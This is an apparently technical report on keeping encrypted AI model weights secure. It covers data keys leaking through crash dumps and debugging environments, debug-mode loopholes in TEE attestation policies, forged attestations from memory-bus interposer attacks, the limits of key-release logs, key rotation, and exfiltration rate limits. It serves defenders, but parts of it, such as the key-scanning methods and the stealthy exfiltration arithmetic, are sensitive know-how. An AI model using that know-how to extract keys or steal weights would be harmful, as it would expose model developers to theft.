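Companies often send dumps to colleagues in other countries or to outside software makers (Kaul, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2021, *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling*). A company that needs dumps can try to remove the secrets from them first.

Satvat and Saxena's *Crashing Privacy* (2018) examined browser crash reports collected over six years, about 2.5 million according to Ding and colleagues. The reports contained more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses. Satvat and Saxena proposed that the browser mask sensitive data on the user's machine, using a list of data types that developers define in advance.

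KLASSIFI, a system that Kaul and colleagues built at IBM, also searches for types of data that somebody has described. It uses word lists, text patterns and trained classifiers to find data such as names and credit card numbers, and it leaves the structure of the dump intact so that debugging tools can still read it. It processed a 128 GB file in 84 minutes, while customers surveyed by IBM said their existing systems took several days for dumps of this kind.

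A raw key has no pattern that such a system could recognize. Users can give KLASSIFI a file or database of sensitive values to look for, but finding data keys this way would require giving it readable copies of the keys. The system can also produce a report of everything it has removed. Kaul and colleagues rightly advise restricting access to that report as tightly as access to the original dump.

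Ding and colleagues do the reverse, with a tool that keeps the data engineers commonly use and blanks everything else. It mostly keeps pointers, which are numbers that give addresses in memory, because most crashes and attacks involve a corrupted pointer. They tested it on 13,390 crash reports from four widely used programs, including Firefox, and one program from a hacking contest. It removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from full dumps and 49.0% from minidumps, though the paper's conclusion gives 86.6% and 40.9% without explanation. Two systems that sort crash reports by cause put the cleaned reports in the same groups as the originals.

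The tool keeps a piece of a key only if it looks like something worth keeping, such as a valid address. If the crashed program uses a terabyte of memory, about 2⁴⁰ bytes, on a machine with 64-bit addresses, a random eight-byte value is a valid address with a probability of 2⁴⁰/2⁶⁴, or about one in 17 million. The tool would almost always blank all four eight-byte pieces of D, so the 19% figure is not a key's chance of surviving in a full dump. It would blank most of the decrypted weights for the same reason. Fragments might still survive, because the tool also keeps anything that resembles the remains of an attack.

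For keys, this approach looks much better than searching for known patterns, since nobody has to know what a key looks like. Its weakness is that engineers will want exceptions. Ding and colleagues suggest that some volunteers could still submit complete dumps for debugging, and a developer who allows the same for difficult faults will again have unredacted dumps.

Cleaning a crash report just before sending it leaves the original on the machine where the crash happened. *CR-ATTACKER* (Kim, You and Shin) studied crash-reporting systems in which one program stores the report locally and another sends it to the software's maker. The program that collects the dump gives up its privileges in two steps, and an attacker can substitute another process between them. Kim and colleagues showed that this lets a user without special privileges read other programs' memory. Redaction therefore has to happen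 before any data is written to disk.

### Why scanners miss keys

A developer can also scan dumps for keys, either before the dumps leave a server or later, when searching for outside copies. While investigating the Storm-0558 theft, Microsoft found that such scanning has limits.

Scanners find passwords and login tokens mostly by looking for text in a familiar format. A 256-bit key in memory is 32 bytes without a label, and any 32 bytes could be a key. A scanner can look for data that seems random, but compressed files seem random too. This test works especially badly on a weight server, because its memory may be full of encrypted weights, and good encryption makes data look as random as a key. One gigabyte of E(D, W) would produce about a billion false positives, one for each position where a key might begin.

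The search becomes practical if the scanner has a way to check each candidate. Key check values, which many HSMs can output, are often 24 bits long and typically come from encrypting a block of zeros with the key. A 64 GiB dump contains 2³⁶ bytes, so a key could begin at about 2³⁶ positions. At each one, the scanner takes the next 32 bytes, computes their check value and compares it with the check value of D. A wrong candidate passes once in 2²⁴ tries on average, which leaves

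2³⁶ / 2²⁴ = 2¹² = 4,096 chance matches.

With a 128-bit check value, the expected number of chance matches is 2³⁶/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁹², which is practically zero. At ten million candidates a second, one processor core would need just under two hours to test the whole dump.

A team that has the encrypted weights can try all 4,096 matches on them to see whether one works. With only the short check value, the team can't tell whether the dump contains the key, because the number of chance matches typically varies by about 64 from one dump to the next and a single real key would not stand out. Programs often store keys at addresses divisible by eight, and a scanner that tests only those positions reduces the chance matches to 512, but it misses a key that arrived in the middle of a message. To make dumps easier to search for keys, a developer should record a 128-bit check value for each data key when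 creating it. This value doesn't help anyone work out a random 256-bit key.

An expanded AES key is much easier to find, because a scanner can recognize it without any prior information about it. The test for expanded keys dates from 2008, when researchers were studying cold-boot attacks. In these attacks, a thief cuts a computer's power and reads its memory chips before the contents fade. Chips cooled to −50 °C kept their contents for several minutes with few errors.

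At each position in memory, the researchers' program treated the next bytes as a key schedule and checked whether each part followed from the parts around it. In the schedule of a 256-bit key, the first 32 bytes determine the other 208. Random data would pass with a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁶⁴, so the program could tolerate many wrong bits without false alarms. It found the keys of five disk-encryption systems, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault.

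Defenders can run the same test on their own dumps. It finds only key schedules, so it misses D if the program erased the schedule but not the original 32 bytes. The 2008 program also required the schedule to be in one piece and in the standard byte order, so the test must be adapted for libraries that store it differently.

A scanner can use the public key to find an RSA private key, which many systems use for signatures. The private key normally includes two large prime numbers whose product, the modulus, is part of the public key, so the scanner can check whether the number at each position in memory divides the modulus. Programs also tend to store these keys in a standard format. By searching for the first few bytes of that format, the 2008 researchers found several copies of a web server's private key without any false alarms.

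Machine learning can narrow down a search for keys that have no such structure. *Predicting SSH keys in Open SSH Memory dumps* (2024) describes SmartKex, which discards the parts of a dump that don't look random enough and uses a classifier to pick 128-byte slices that probably contain a key. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025), SmartKex had a recall of 99.62%, missing fewer than one in 200 of the slices with keys, and took about 0.4 seconds per dump. Its developers accepted more false alarms to reach that recall. SmartKex still has to try every possible key within the slices it picks.

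That result comes from dumps of a single program, OpenSSH. On a server whose memory is full of encrypted weights, SmartKex would probably select so many slices that it would save little work.

A scan that finds nothing shows only that the dump doesn't contain a key in any of the forms tested. A search for 32 consecutive bytes misses a key written out as text, one in a compressed dump that nobody unpacked, and one split between two parts of memory that aren't adjacent in the file. The machine that runs the scan also needs protection, since it reads every dump in full, including any keys.

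### Dumps from inside a confidential virtual machine

If the host takes a snapshot of a confidential virtual machine, it gets only encrypted data. But software inside the virtual machine, including its kernel and crash handler, works with readable memory. If the kernel or crash handler writes a dump, the file contains D in readable form.

The dump file normally ends up on a virtual disk that the host provides. Unless the virtual machine encrypts that disk, the host's operator can read the dump and find the key that the TEE was supposed to keep from them. The same applies to the virtual machine's swap file. Encrypting each dump for a debugging team keeps it from the host, but the team creates a readable copy wherever it decrypts the dump.

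The safest virtual machine for loading weights has no swap file and writes no dumps. If these settings are part of the software image that the hardware measures, the key management service can refuse to release D to any image that allows dumps. But a measurement taken at start-up doesn't change if an administrator inside the virtual machine turns dumps on later, so the image must not let anyone do this. Testers who try to dump the memory, as NVIDIA's acceptance tests require, should therefore try from inside the virtual machine as well as from the host. They should also try the accelerator's debugging tools, which may be able to dump its memory, where the decrypted weights are.

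## Debug modes and debugging environments

A debug mode is a hardware or software setting that opens protected memory to inspection. A debugging environment is where engineers take production data, such as a crash dump, to examine a fault. Either can give someone a readable copy of a data key. A debug mode exposes the key on the server that requested it, so the key-release log has an entry for that server. If engineers copy data to a debugging environment, a key may go with it, and the log has no entry for the new location.

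### How an AWS enclave gets a key

AWS makes both a TEE and a key management service, so its documentation covers every step of a release that depends on attestation. An AWS enclave is a stripped-down virtual machine with no disk or network connection of its own, which runs beside an ordinary "parent" machine. Its attestation document contains six measurements, listed in AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*:

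| Measurement | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's software image |
| PCR1 | The kernel and start-up files |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The parent machine's role, which determines its permissions |
| PCR4 | The individual parent machine |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image |

The program in the enclave obtains the data key D through the exchange described earlier, in which the service encrypts D under a temporary public key from the attestation. On AWS, only software inside the enclave can request an attestation document. The hypervisor adds the measurements to the document and signs it. The service then compares these measurements with those in the master key's policy. If the policy requires a particular image, the service refuses any request without a valid document, according to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*. The log also includes the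 measurements that a policy can test. If the request passes, AWS returns D only in encrypted form.

A policy that names PCR0 accepts only one image, so an administrator has to change the policy with every software update. AWS recommends checking PCR3 and PCR8 together because that policy keeps working after an update, but it also accepts every image signed with the same certificate. Test builds therefore need their own certificate. If engineers sign them with the production certificate, the service will release D to a test build that writes its memory to a log, even with debug mode off.

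Debug mode lets engineers read the enclave's console output from the parent machine. It also makes AWS set all the measurements in the attestation document to zero, so a key request fails under any policy that requires a real measurement. The key is released only if an administrator changes the policy to expect zeros or removes the check.

Accepting zeros is more dangerous than exposing a console, because every program has the same measurements in debug mode. Someone who can start an enclave under the right account can run a program that requests D and prints it. The key management service can accept these documents, although AWS warns that they "can't be used for cryptographic attestation". Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a tutorial from a company that sells enclave software, has readers test access to the service with a debug enclave before a production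 one. Anjuna adds that debug enclaves should never get production secrets. A reader who tests with a production key and forgets to remove the zeros from its policy afterwards leaves the key open to any program run in debug mode.

### Where other hardware reports its debug status

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, have a separate field for debugging. So do NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs).

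| Hardware | Where the debug status appears | What debugging opens |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The measurements, which become zeros | Console output |
| Intel TDX | Bit 0 of the attributes field | The virtual machine's memory and processor state |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Bit 19 of the guest policy | The virtual machine's memory |
| NVIDIA GPUs | The "dbgstat" claim, and the report of the GPU's mode | In "devtools" mode, performance counters |

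On Intel and AMD hardware, turning on debugging doesn't change the measurement of the software. If a policy checks only for measurement X, the service will release D to the approved image even when the debug bit is 1 and the host can read the virtual machine's memory. The policy also has to require a debug bit of 0. An administrator who has worked only with AWS enclaves could easily leave out this check, because AWS replaces a debug-mode enclave's measurements with zeros, so checking the measurement is enough there.

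A verifier needs to check NVIDIA's GPUs separately. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can report about a GPU, including its debug status ("dbgstat") and whether Secure Boot is on ("secboot"). Secure Boot restricts which firmware can start. A GPU can have confidential computing on, off or in devtools mode. Devtools mode opens performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. When confidential computing is fully on, the hardware disables these counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is computing.

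An operator can end up in devtools mode by copying an example. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user noted that the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide used devtools and asked whether "on" was possible. The answer was yes, but the thread also includes a report that the driver failed after someone switched to "on". An engineer who hit that failure close to a deadline might well go back to devtools.

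The GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine that controls it, so a check has to cover both. Intel's attestation service can check them together. The server collects evidence from each processor, and Intel checks its own part and sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA. The resulting statement covers both, so a key management service can apply one policy to it, but that policy still has to name the debug fields.

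The server also has to attest again after a GPU reset. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found that the GPU can store a mode change on the card and apply it at the next reset. An attestation from before the reset may therefore show the old mode.

### Policies loosened during an outage

Suppose a driver update changes the measurement of a developer's servers. When the servers next restart, the key management service correctly refuses to release D, and the model goes offline. Engineers can't look inside the virtual machines because debugging is off. An administrator adds the new measurement to the policy and removes the requirement that debugging be off, intending to restore it in an hour.

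If an administrator drops the requirement that debug mode be off, servers restarted in debug mode can receive the decryption key, D. Anyone who controls a host can then read D and the decrypted weights from its memory. The key service still logs every release of D, but those logs account for every decryption only if D stays in the environment that received it. Someone who copies D out can decrypt the weights elsewhere without creating a log entry. Later releases carry the same risk until the administrator restores the requirement.

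An investigator can find these releases only if the log shows the debug status. On AWS, it appears in the log as zeros. Prowler, a tool that looks for unsafe cloud settings, has a check called *No Nitro Enclave debug-mode attestation observed against this KMS key* that searches AWS's logs for these zeros and flags the keys involved. The log entry also contains an identifier that investigators can use to find the parent machine. By default, the check covers the past 90 days and up to 5,000 events. If the event limit counts every enclave request, a fleet of 1,000 enclaves that each request a key once a day would reach it in five days.

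A policy that names a real image hash refuses debug enclaves, because debug mode sets that measurement to zero. Prowler's warning that policies tied to measurements release keys to debug enclaves is therefore too broad, and its own remedy is to require non-zero measurements. Prowler also mentions zeros only in PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, whereas AWS says that all the measurements become zero. If Prowler's shorter list were complete, a policy that checks only the role and certificate measurements would accept debug enclaves. A developer can test this by having a debug enclave request a sample key.

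With Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware, the key management service has to record the debug fields itself. The log entries that NVIDIA recommends include the policy version. From this, an investigator could learn that the service was accepting debug mode at the time, but not which servers were using it. Storing the whole attestation with each entry solves this and takes only a few kilobytes.

During an outage, the safest course is to approve the new measurement and leave the debug check unchanged. If engineers need debug mode, they can load a model with random weights under a separate key. Requiring two people to approve a policy change and making exceptions expire automatically would also help. If the service has already released D to a server in debug mode, the developer should encrypt the weights under a new data key.

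### Debug access to an HSM

Manufacturers often leave connectors on circuit boards so that their engineers can test the boards. In 2025, researchers at Google reported several flaws in Entrust's nShield HSMs, including one that gave debug access through such a connector. The affected products are servers that contain an HSM card and a separate circuit board that manages the case.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes how an attacker with physical access could open the case without leaving evidence and gain debug access to that board. A related entry, GitHub's *GHSA-h78c-68qv-3qg9* (2025), covers access to the other internal parts without signs of tampering. According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-59696*, the attacker could also change or erase the device's record of tamper events. GitHub's *GHSA-w5fv-rcj5-pmj9* (2025) reports that a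 user with full control of the server's operating system could alter the board's firmware without authentication and without opening the case.

The published descriptions do not mention any recovered keys. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* states that the testers did not reach the HSM card or the keys in it. Entrust issued an update, stressed that an attacker would need time alone with the device, and said it had received no reports of exploitation. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* lists 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as the corrected software versions.

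Entrust's reply deals mainly with a USB port on one model, but the catalogue entries, published three months later, cover three products and several ways to attack them. The assurance about keys also comes from Entrust itself. It is plausible, because the card is designed to protect keys from the server around it. But an attacker who controls that server might still interfere with requests on their way to the card, and an intact label and an empty tamper record would no longer be good evidence that nobody had opened the case.

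### Forged attestations

A policy that checks every debug field still relies on the attestation being genuine. In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that undermined attestation on Intel or AMD processors. All three required physical access to the server. The attackers put a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to observe or interfere with the data passing through. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers.

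Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer for under $1,000, compared with an earlier published estimate of about $170,000. They also needed control of the host's operating system, which TEEs are supposed to withstand. Their attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them and, in some programs, work out a key. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

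The team recovered a key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status. The machine's attestations depend on that key, so the team could then sign false attestations with any measurements they chose. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

A key management service that received such an attestation would find the approved measurement and a debug bit of 0. It would then release D to an unprotected program and log what looked like a normal release to a TEE. Researchers have demonstrated something close to this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a staff member at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, reports that the WireTap researchers recovered an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes. They then used a forged attestation to join the test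 version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs for confidentiality, and received a secret that the network's computers share.

Chuang and colleagues instead extracted one computer's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain Secret Network's master key, without forging anything. Breaking into one computer was enough because every computer that validates the network's transactions holds the same master key. This is a good argument against releasing a master key to TEEs when a data key would do.

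The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPUs, though the researchers didn't break into one. They presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, passed NVIDIA's check and ran programs without a TEE. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, which configures the GPU and holds the sensitive data before sending it there. So once an attacker can forge the main processor's attestation, a genuine attestation from a GPU offers little protection.

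The chipmakers do not intend to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also indicated to the TEE.fail team that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

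Some published descriptions of TEEs are more optimistic. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the research institute RAND, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer that sells access to its models running in confidential virtual machines, does list physical attacks among the remaining risks. But it also says that memory outside the processor is always encrypted, so a copy of it would yield "nothing useful". TEE.fail contradicts this, because the researchers worked out keys from encrypted memory.

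The danger to a developer depends mostly on who can open the servers. In a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker would have to get past guards and biometric locks or recruit an insider. According to Ritual's essay, this is real protection, but TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes once someone is at the machine. In NVIDIA's architecture for running a model on a customer's own machines, the customer could take as long as they needed to fit an interposer. On current processors, that seems a poor arrangement for weights worth stealing.

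A key management service can reduce the risk by checking where a machine is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing similar checks. According to the Ritual essay, attestations from Microsoft's and AWS's clouds include the company's signature, but Google's standard attestation for Intel and AMD virtual machines has no signature showing that the machine is in a Google data centre. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same. Intel has designed a way for any data-centre operator to sign for its processors, but the essay reports that the tools were not yet available.

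Checking the location does not protect the key from the operator. The essay also describes an attack that needs no interposer, in which the host supplies a virtual machine with start-up tables containing code that can read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. If the attestation doesn't cover those tables, the key management service cannot detect the attack.

### Why production data leaves production

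Some faults occur only in production. A race condition may crash a server once in several thousand starts, and engineers may never reproduce it on a test machine. Other faults, such as a calculation that overflows only with particular weights, depend on the model. The dump from the failed server may be the only evidence.

Protecting production more strictly makes this problem worse. If engineers can't log in to a confidential virtual machine or attach a debugger to it, they depend on the data it sends out, and they prefer to examine that data on machines where they can install tools and try things. Microsoft has said that it once had no rule against moving crash dumps out of its signing environment. A company could easily fail to write such a rule, because the people who move a dump are trying to repair a service.

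Monitoring systems automatically and continuously collect programs' logs, along with traces that follow a request from one machine to the next. NVIDIA requires its reference design to keep prompts, model data and keys out of logs and traces. This is as important as controlling dumps, because nobody reviews each log line before it leaves. A logging statement that prints a message buffer when a request fails could copy D to a monitoring system that hundreds of employees can search.

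### Rules for moving production data

Under a safe rule, engineers first check whether the data has to move. They can often run their tools on a restricted machine in the production network and take out only a short written result, such as the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash. A 64 GB dump is too large for anyone to read, but a second person can read such a list in a minute.

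If a dump has to move, the developer should treat it as containing D, even after a clean scan. Before moving it, the developer can make D much less useful by encrypting the weights under a new data key, which takes only minutes, and deleting the old encrypted files, including those in backups. A thief who had already copied the old file could still decrypt it with D, and a new key doesn't protect any readable weights in the dump. If the dump contains a large part of the weights, its destination needs the same protection as the model.

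The rule should also require:

- approval from someone other than the engineer who wants the data;
- a record of the file's hash, the server it came from, its destination and everyone who opens it;
- access rules at the destination as strict as those at the source, with accounts that engineers don't also use for email and ordinary office work;
- a deletion date that also applies to backups and to any extracts that engineers have made.

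If the developer learns long after a repair that an intruder was in the debugging environment in April, it can use the record to list the dumps stored there at the time and match them with key releases on the servers they came from. Without the record, it would have to suspect every key that any server had ever received. The record won't include copies that engineers make without permission, so the debugging environment should also prevent downloads.

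If approval takes two days, an engineer trying to fix a failing service will look for another way to get the file. A developer can prevent this by keeping approvers on call and providing a restricted machine with the debugging tools already installed.

### Test systems with production keys

Developers normally try out new software on test servers before it reaches production. The quickest way to set one up is to copy a production server's configuration, which may include permission to use its master key. The test server can then load the real model, and the log records each release to that server. But test servers tend to have debug modes turned on, more users and unreviewed code, so an intruder who wants D would sensibly start there.

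The test system should have its own cloud account and master key, with no permission to use the production key. It also needs weights that nobody would want to steal. A file of random numbers in the same format as the real model takes just as long to load, and tests encryption, key release and memory use equally well. For tests that need sensible answers, a developer can use a model with public weights.

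Engineers should not build keys into a test image either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the enclave's program is normally not secret, and that anyone who has the image can extract any secret in it. They also recommend protecting the machines that build these images, because an attacker who adds malicious code there can get it into the enclave, where the weights are readable. If the developer approves the image without noticing the malicious code, the key management service will release D to that code under a valid measurement, with debugging off.

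Occasionally a fault occurs only with the real weights. Engineers can build an image that reports more about the part of the program that failed, have someone review it, and run it in a production TEE with debugging off. The image has its own measurement, which an administrator has to add to the policy and should remove when the test is over. Key releases to this image are easy to pick out in the log, and the review can confirm that the extra reports contain neither keys nor weights.

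## What the log can still show once a key has been copied

Anyone with a copy of a key outside hardware protection can decrypt weights without contacting the key management service. A key-release log can therefore omit decryptions even if it is genuine, has not been tampered with, and records every release.

### One model, two keys and a clean log

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 3 March, with weights W that fill a 1 TB file. The build machine requests a data key D, encrypts the weights and puts E(D, W) and E(M, D) in cloud storage. By the end of June, 40 servers have loaded the model once each, so the log has 41 entries.

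In late March an intruder copies the encrypted file from the storage account. On 10 April a server crashes while loading the model and writes a dump containing D, which an engineer moves to a debugging environment. On 20 May the intruder finds the dump there and copies the 32 bytes of D. Decrypting the file at one gigabyte a second takes the intruder 17 minutes.

At the end of June an auditor examines the log. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain, and the chain is intact. All 41 entries match machines that the developer owns. The auditor can correctly report that the service released D only to approved machines, but would be wrong to add that nobody else had decrypted the weights. That guarantee held only while D stayed in the environment that received it, and the dump took a copy of D outside.

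If the intruder had copied the master key M instead, they would also have needed E(M, D), which was in the same storage account. The log would have had the same 41 entries, as it would have without a theft.

A log with no suspicious entries is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen the weights. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of an unauthorized decryption at p before looking at the log, and thinks that a share q of thieves would use a copied key. The others would use the service and leave an entry that the auditor would recognize. After seeing no such entry, the auditor should put the chance at

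pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If p is 5%, the probability of theft given a clean log is zero if every thief has to use the service, 2.6% if half of them would have a copied key, and still 5% if all of them would. Once the auditor learns that an intruder has D, the estimate should rise well above 5%, and the log can't lower it.

### What the entries are still good for

The 41 entries are still true, and they can help an investigator find out how D was copied. The build machine's entry gives the earliest possible date for a copy, because D did not exist before then. The log also lists every machine that received D. If the copy came from a crash dump or a debugging session, it came from one of those machines, so the investigator can start by checking them and any data engineers took from them.

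Sometimes the log contains evidence of the theft itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may run an enclave program that the developer retired because of a security flaw. If the key's policy still accepts that program, the service releases D to it, and the attacker can use the flaw to extract D. The log would then show the retired program's measurement, perhaps months after the last legitimate server stopped using it.

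The log is less helpful if the thief copied M. The service never releases M, so no entry can show where the copy came from. But the log records each request for a new data key under M, and a developer who labelled those requests can use them to list the models at risk.

### Three kinds of loss

How bad a loss is depends on what else the thief has to obtain. In the table, K is the wrapping key that encrypts a backup of M.

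| What the thief has | What else the thief needs | What the key-release log shows | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master key M | E(M, D) and E(D, W), usually stored together | The developer's own requests, and nothing the thief does with M | How many data keys the developer wrapped under M |
| The data key D | E(D, W) | The release that the copy came from, if it came from a server, but not the thief's decryption | D opens one model, or part of one |
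| The backup E(K, M), without K | K or an HSM that holds it, then E(M, D) and E(D, W) | Nothing about the theft, or about later use of the backup elsewhere | The secrecy of K |

A stolen backup is harmless as long as K is a random 256-bit key and stays secret. The developer should still act, because the thief can recover M if K ever leaks, and the leak may go unnoticed. The developer can replace M and the data keys and encrypt the weights again, or destroy every copy of K, which makes both the stolen backup and the developer's own useless. At the highest of its five security levels, RAND (2024) avoids the problem by barring systems for recovering keys, at the risk of losing the model if an HSM breaks.

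A developer can also reduce how much each key decrypts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. If 16 servers each load a sixteenth of the weights, the developer can encrypt each part under its own data key, so a dump from one server exposes only that part. Leaks from several servers may still expose too much. RAND points out that many models consist of separate "experts", and that a quarter of the weights, for example, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

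### Why forged signatures are easier to notice

A thief with a signing key has to present each forged login to a service, which can log it, as happened with Storm-0558. The owner can also revoke the key, and the thief's copy becomes useless once every service rejects its signatures.

Someone with a copy of M can decrypt without using any service that could refuse or log the decryption. The developer can disable M in the key management service, but this stops only people who use the service. Similarly, someone with a copied SIM key can decrypt recorded phone calls without going through a service.

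Sometimes a computer checks a forged software update offline and keeps no record of it, and sometimes a thief who has decrypted weights reveals the theft by a later action, such as publishing them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of someone irreversibly leaking one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. But a government or company that wants to use a stolen model privately has no reason to publish it. According to RAND, it needs only the model's architecture, which it may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, which is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

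### Replacing the keys

Replacing a stolen signing key works well as long as services stop accepting the old one. With encrypted weights, the result depends on which key the developer replaces and whether it also re-encrypts the weights.

Suppose an intruder has a copy of the master key, now called M₁. The developer rotates the key, so the service creates M₂ and uses it to wrap new data keys. E(M₁, D) is still in storage, and the service has to keep M₁ so that the servers can load the model. The intruder can still unwrap E(M₁, D) with the copied key.

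The developer can go further by having the service unwrap D and wrap it again under M₂, then deleting E(M₁, D). This helps only if the intruder hasn't already taken E(M₁, D). If they have, they can recover D, which still decrypts the current weight file.

A more thorough response is to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key D₂, wrap D₂ under M₂ and delete the old files. The table shows whether a thief could read an encrypted weight file stolen after each of these changes.

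| What the developer does | If the thief has M₁ | If the thief has D |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates the master key and leaves the old files in place | Readable | Readable |
| Wraps D under M₂ and deletes E(M₁, D) | Readable only if the thief already has E(M₁, D) | Readable |
| Encrypts the weights under D₂, wraps D₂ under M₂ and deletes the old files | Unreadable | Unreadable |

None of this helps if the thief already has the old weight file and can recover D. The new keys could also leak the same way, so the developer has to find out how the old ones did, or at least close every likely route.

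Deleting the old file takes much longer than encrypting the weights again, because copies may exist in other data centres, on servers' disks, in software images and in backups. The developer may also have archived a copy in storage that blocks deletion for years. This normally protects against sabotage, but here it preserves a file that the thief can decrypt.

If nobody copies the new keys, the log is again a complete record of where the new file has been readable. But the old file contains the same weights, so an auditor who wants to know where the model has been readable has to consider both files. For the old file, the log stopped being a complete record when someone copied the key. A model with different weights can have a complete record from the start, though the old model may still be worth stealing.

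### The thief still needs the encrypted file

The main objection to this argument is that the key D is useless without the encrypted weights, E(D, W). A developer whose key has been copied can still log who reads the encrypted file and limit how fast data leaves the network. If nobody has taken the file, the loss of D has done no harm yet.

Storage services can record who read a file, when, and how much of it. These records are most useful when the developer compares them with the key-release log. A server that loads the model normally reads E(D, W) and requests D within a few minutes. A thief with a copied key can read the file without requesting D, so a full read without a matching key release deserves investigation.

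The comparison will produce some false alarms, because backup software and copying between data centres also read the whole file without requesting the key. They normally use a few known accounts, which the developer can list as exceptions, but the comparison will then miss an intruder who takes over one of those accounts. If servers fetch the file from a shared cache, the storage service records one read for many servers, so the developer also needs the cache's log.

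A storage log also identifies accounts, which intruders can take over. RAND reports that in the breach of the password manager LastPass, intruders installed a program that recorded keystrokes on an employee's personal computer, then used that employee's password to reach sensitive material. If a thief copies an encrypted model this way, the storage log will show an employee reading a file they were allowed to read.

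A developer could also set a trap, as RAND suggests, by putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alert if anyone opens it. Many experts think such traps don't work. If the real weights are encrypted, the fake is at least easy to make, because nobody without the key can distinguish a terabyte of random bytes from an encrypted model. A thief with the key would have to open the file to find out it was fake, which would set off the alert.

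### How fast a terabyte can leave

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, it takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. The 256-bit key takes less than three millionths of a second at that speed, and an employee could write it on a piece of paper as 64 characters. Limits on outbound traffic can slow the theft of the file, but they can't stop the theft of the key.

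RAND gives examples of how strict such limits might be. Applied to a 1 TB file, they work out as follows:

| RAND's example | Amount allowed | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code | 10 GB a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| Level 4: 5% a year across all network connections, enforced in hardware | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
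| Level 5: 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network | 600 GB a year | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column is there because RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. A thief can store each weight in four bits with decent results, and may not need every weight. The developer should therefore calculate the percentages from the smaller size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model of an attack and finds that compressing weights makes them easier to steal.

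For this file, the level 5 limit is looser than the level 4 limit. But the level 5 limit is a fixed amount, so it would be stricter for a file larger than 12 TB. RAND also wants several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network. The examples for level 3 are somewhat inconsistent too. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. If they all used their full quotas, 600 GB a year could leave, which is 60% of a 1 TB file instead of 1%. A developer should set the total first and divide it among the researchers.

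Encryption makes these limits more effective because an intruder without the key can't compress the random-looking data or round off weights they can't read. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, they could leave out the least important bits of each weight and decrypt the rest later, but this saves much less space, so they would still have to move most of the terabyte.

An intruder who has D and controls a machine inside the network can decrypt the weights there and compress them before sending them out. If each weight originally took 16 bits, reducing it to four shrinks the file to 250 GB. A copied key therefore weakens the bandwidth limit as well as the log.

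Compression also helps a thief who sends the data out slowly to avoid attention. At one megabit a second, the full file takes 93 days. If the developer has a 2% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.98⁹³, or about 15%. The 250 GB version takes 23 days, which raises that chance to 63%. The 2% figure is only an illustration, but with any constant daily chance of detection, the thief is more likely to finish unnoticed with the smaller file.

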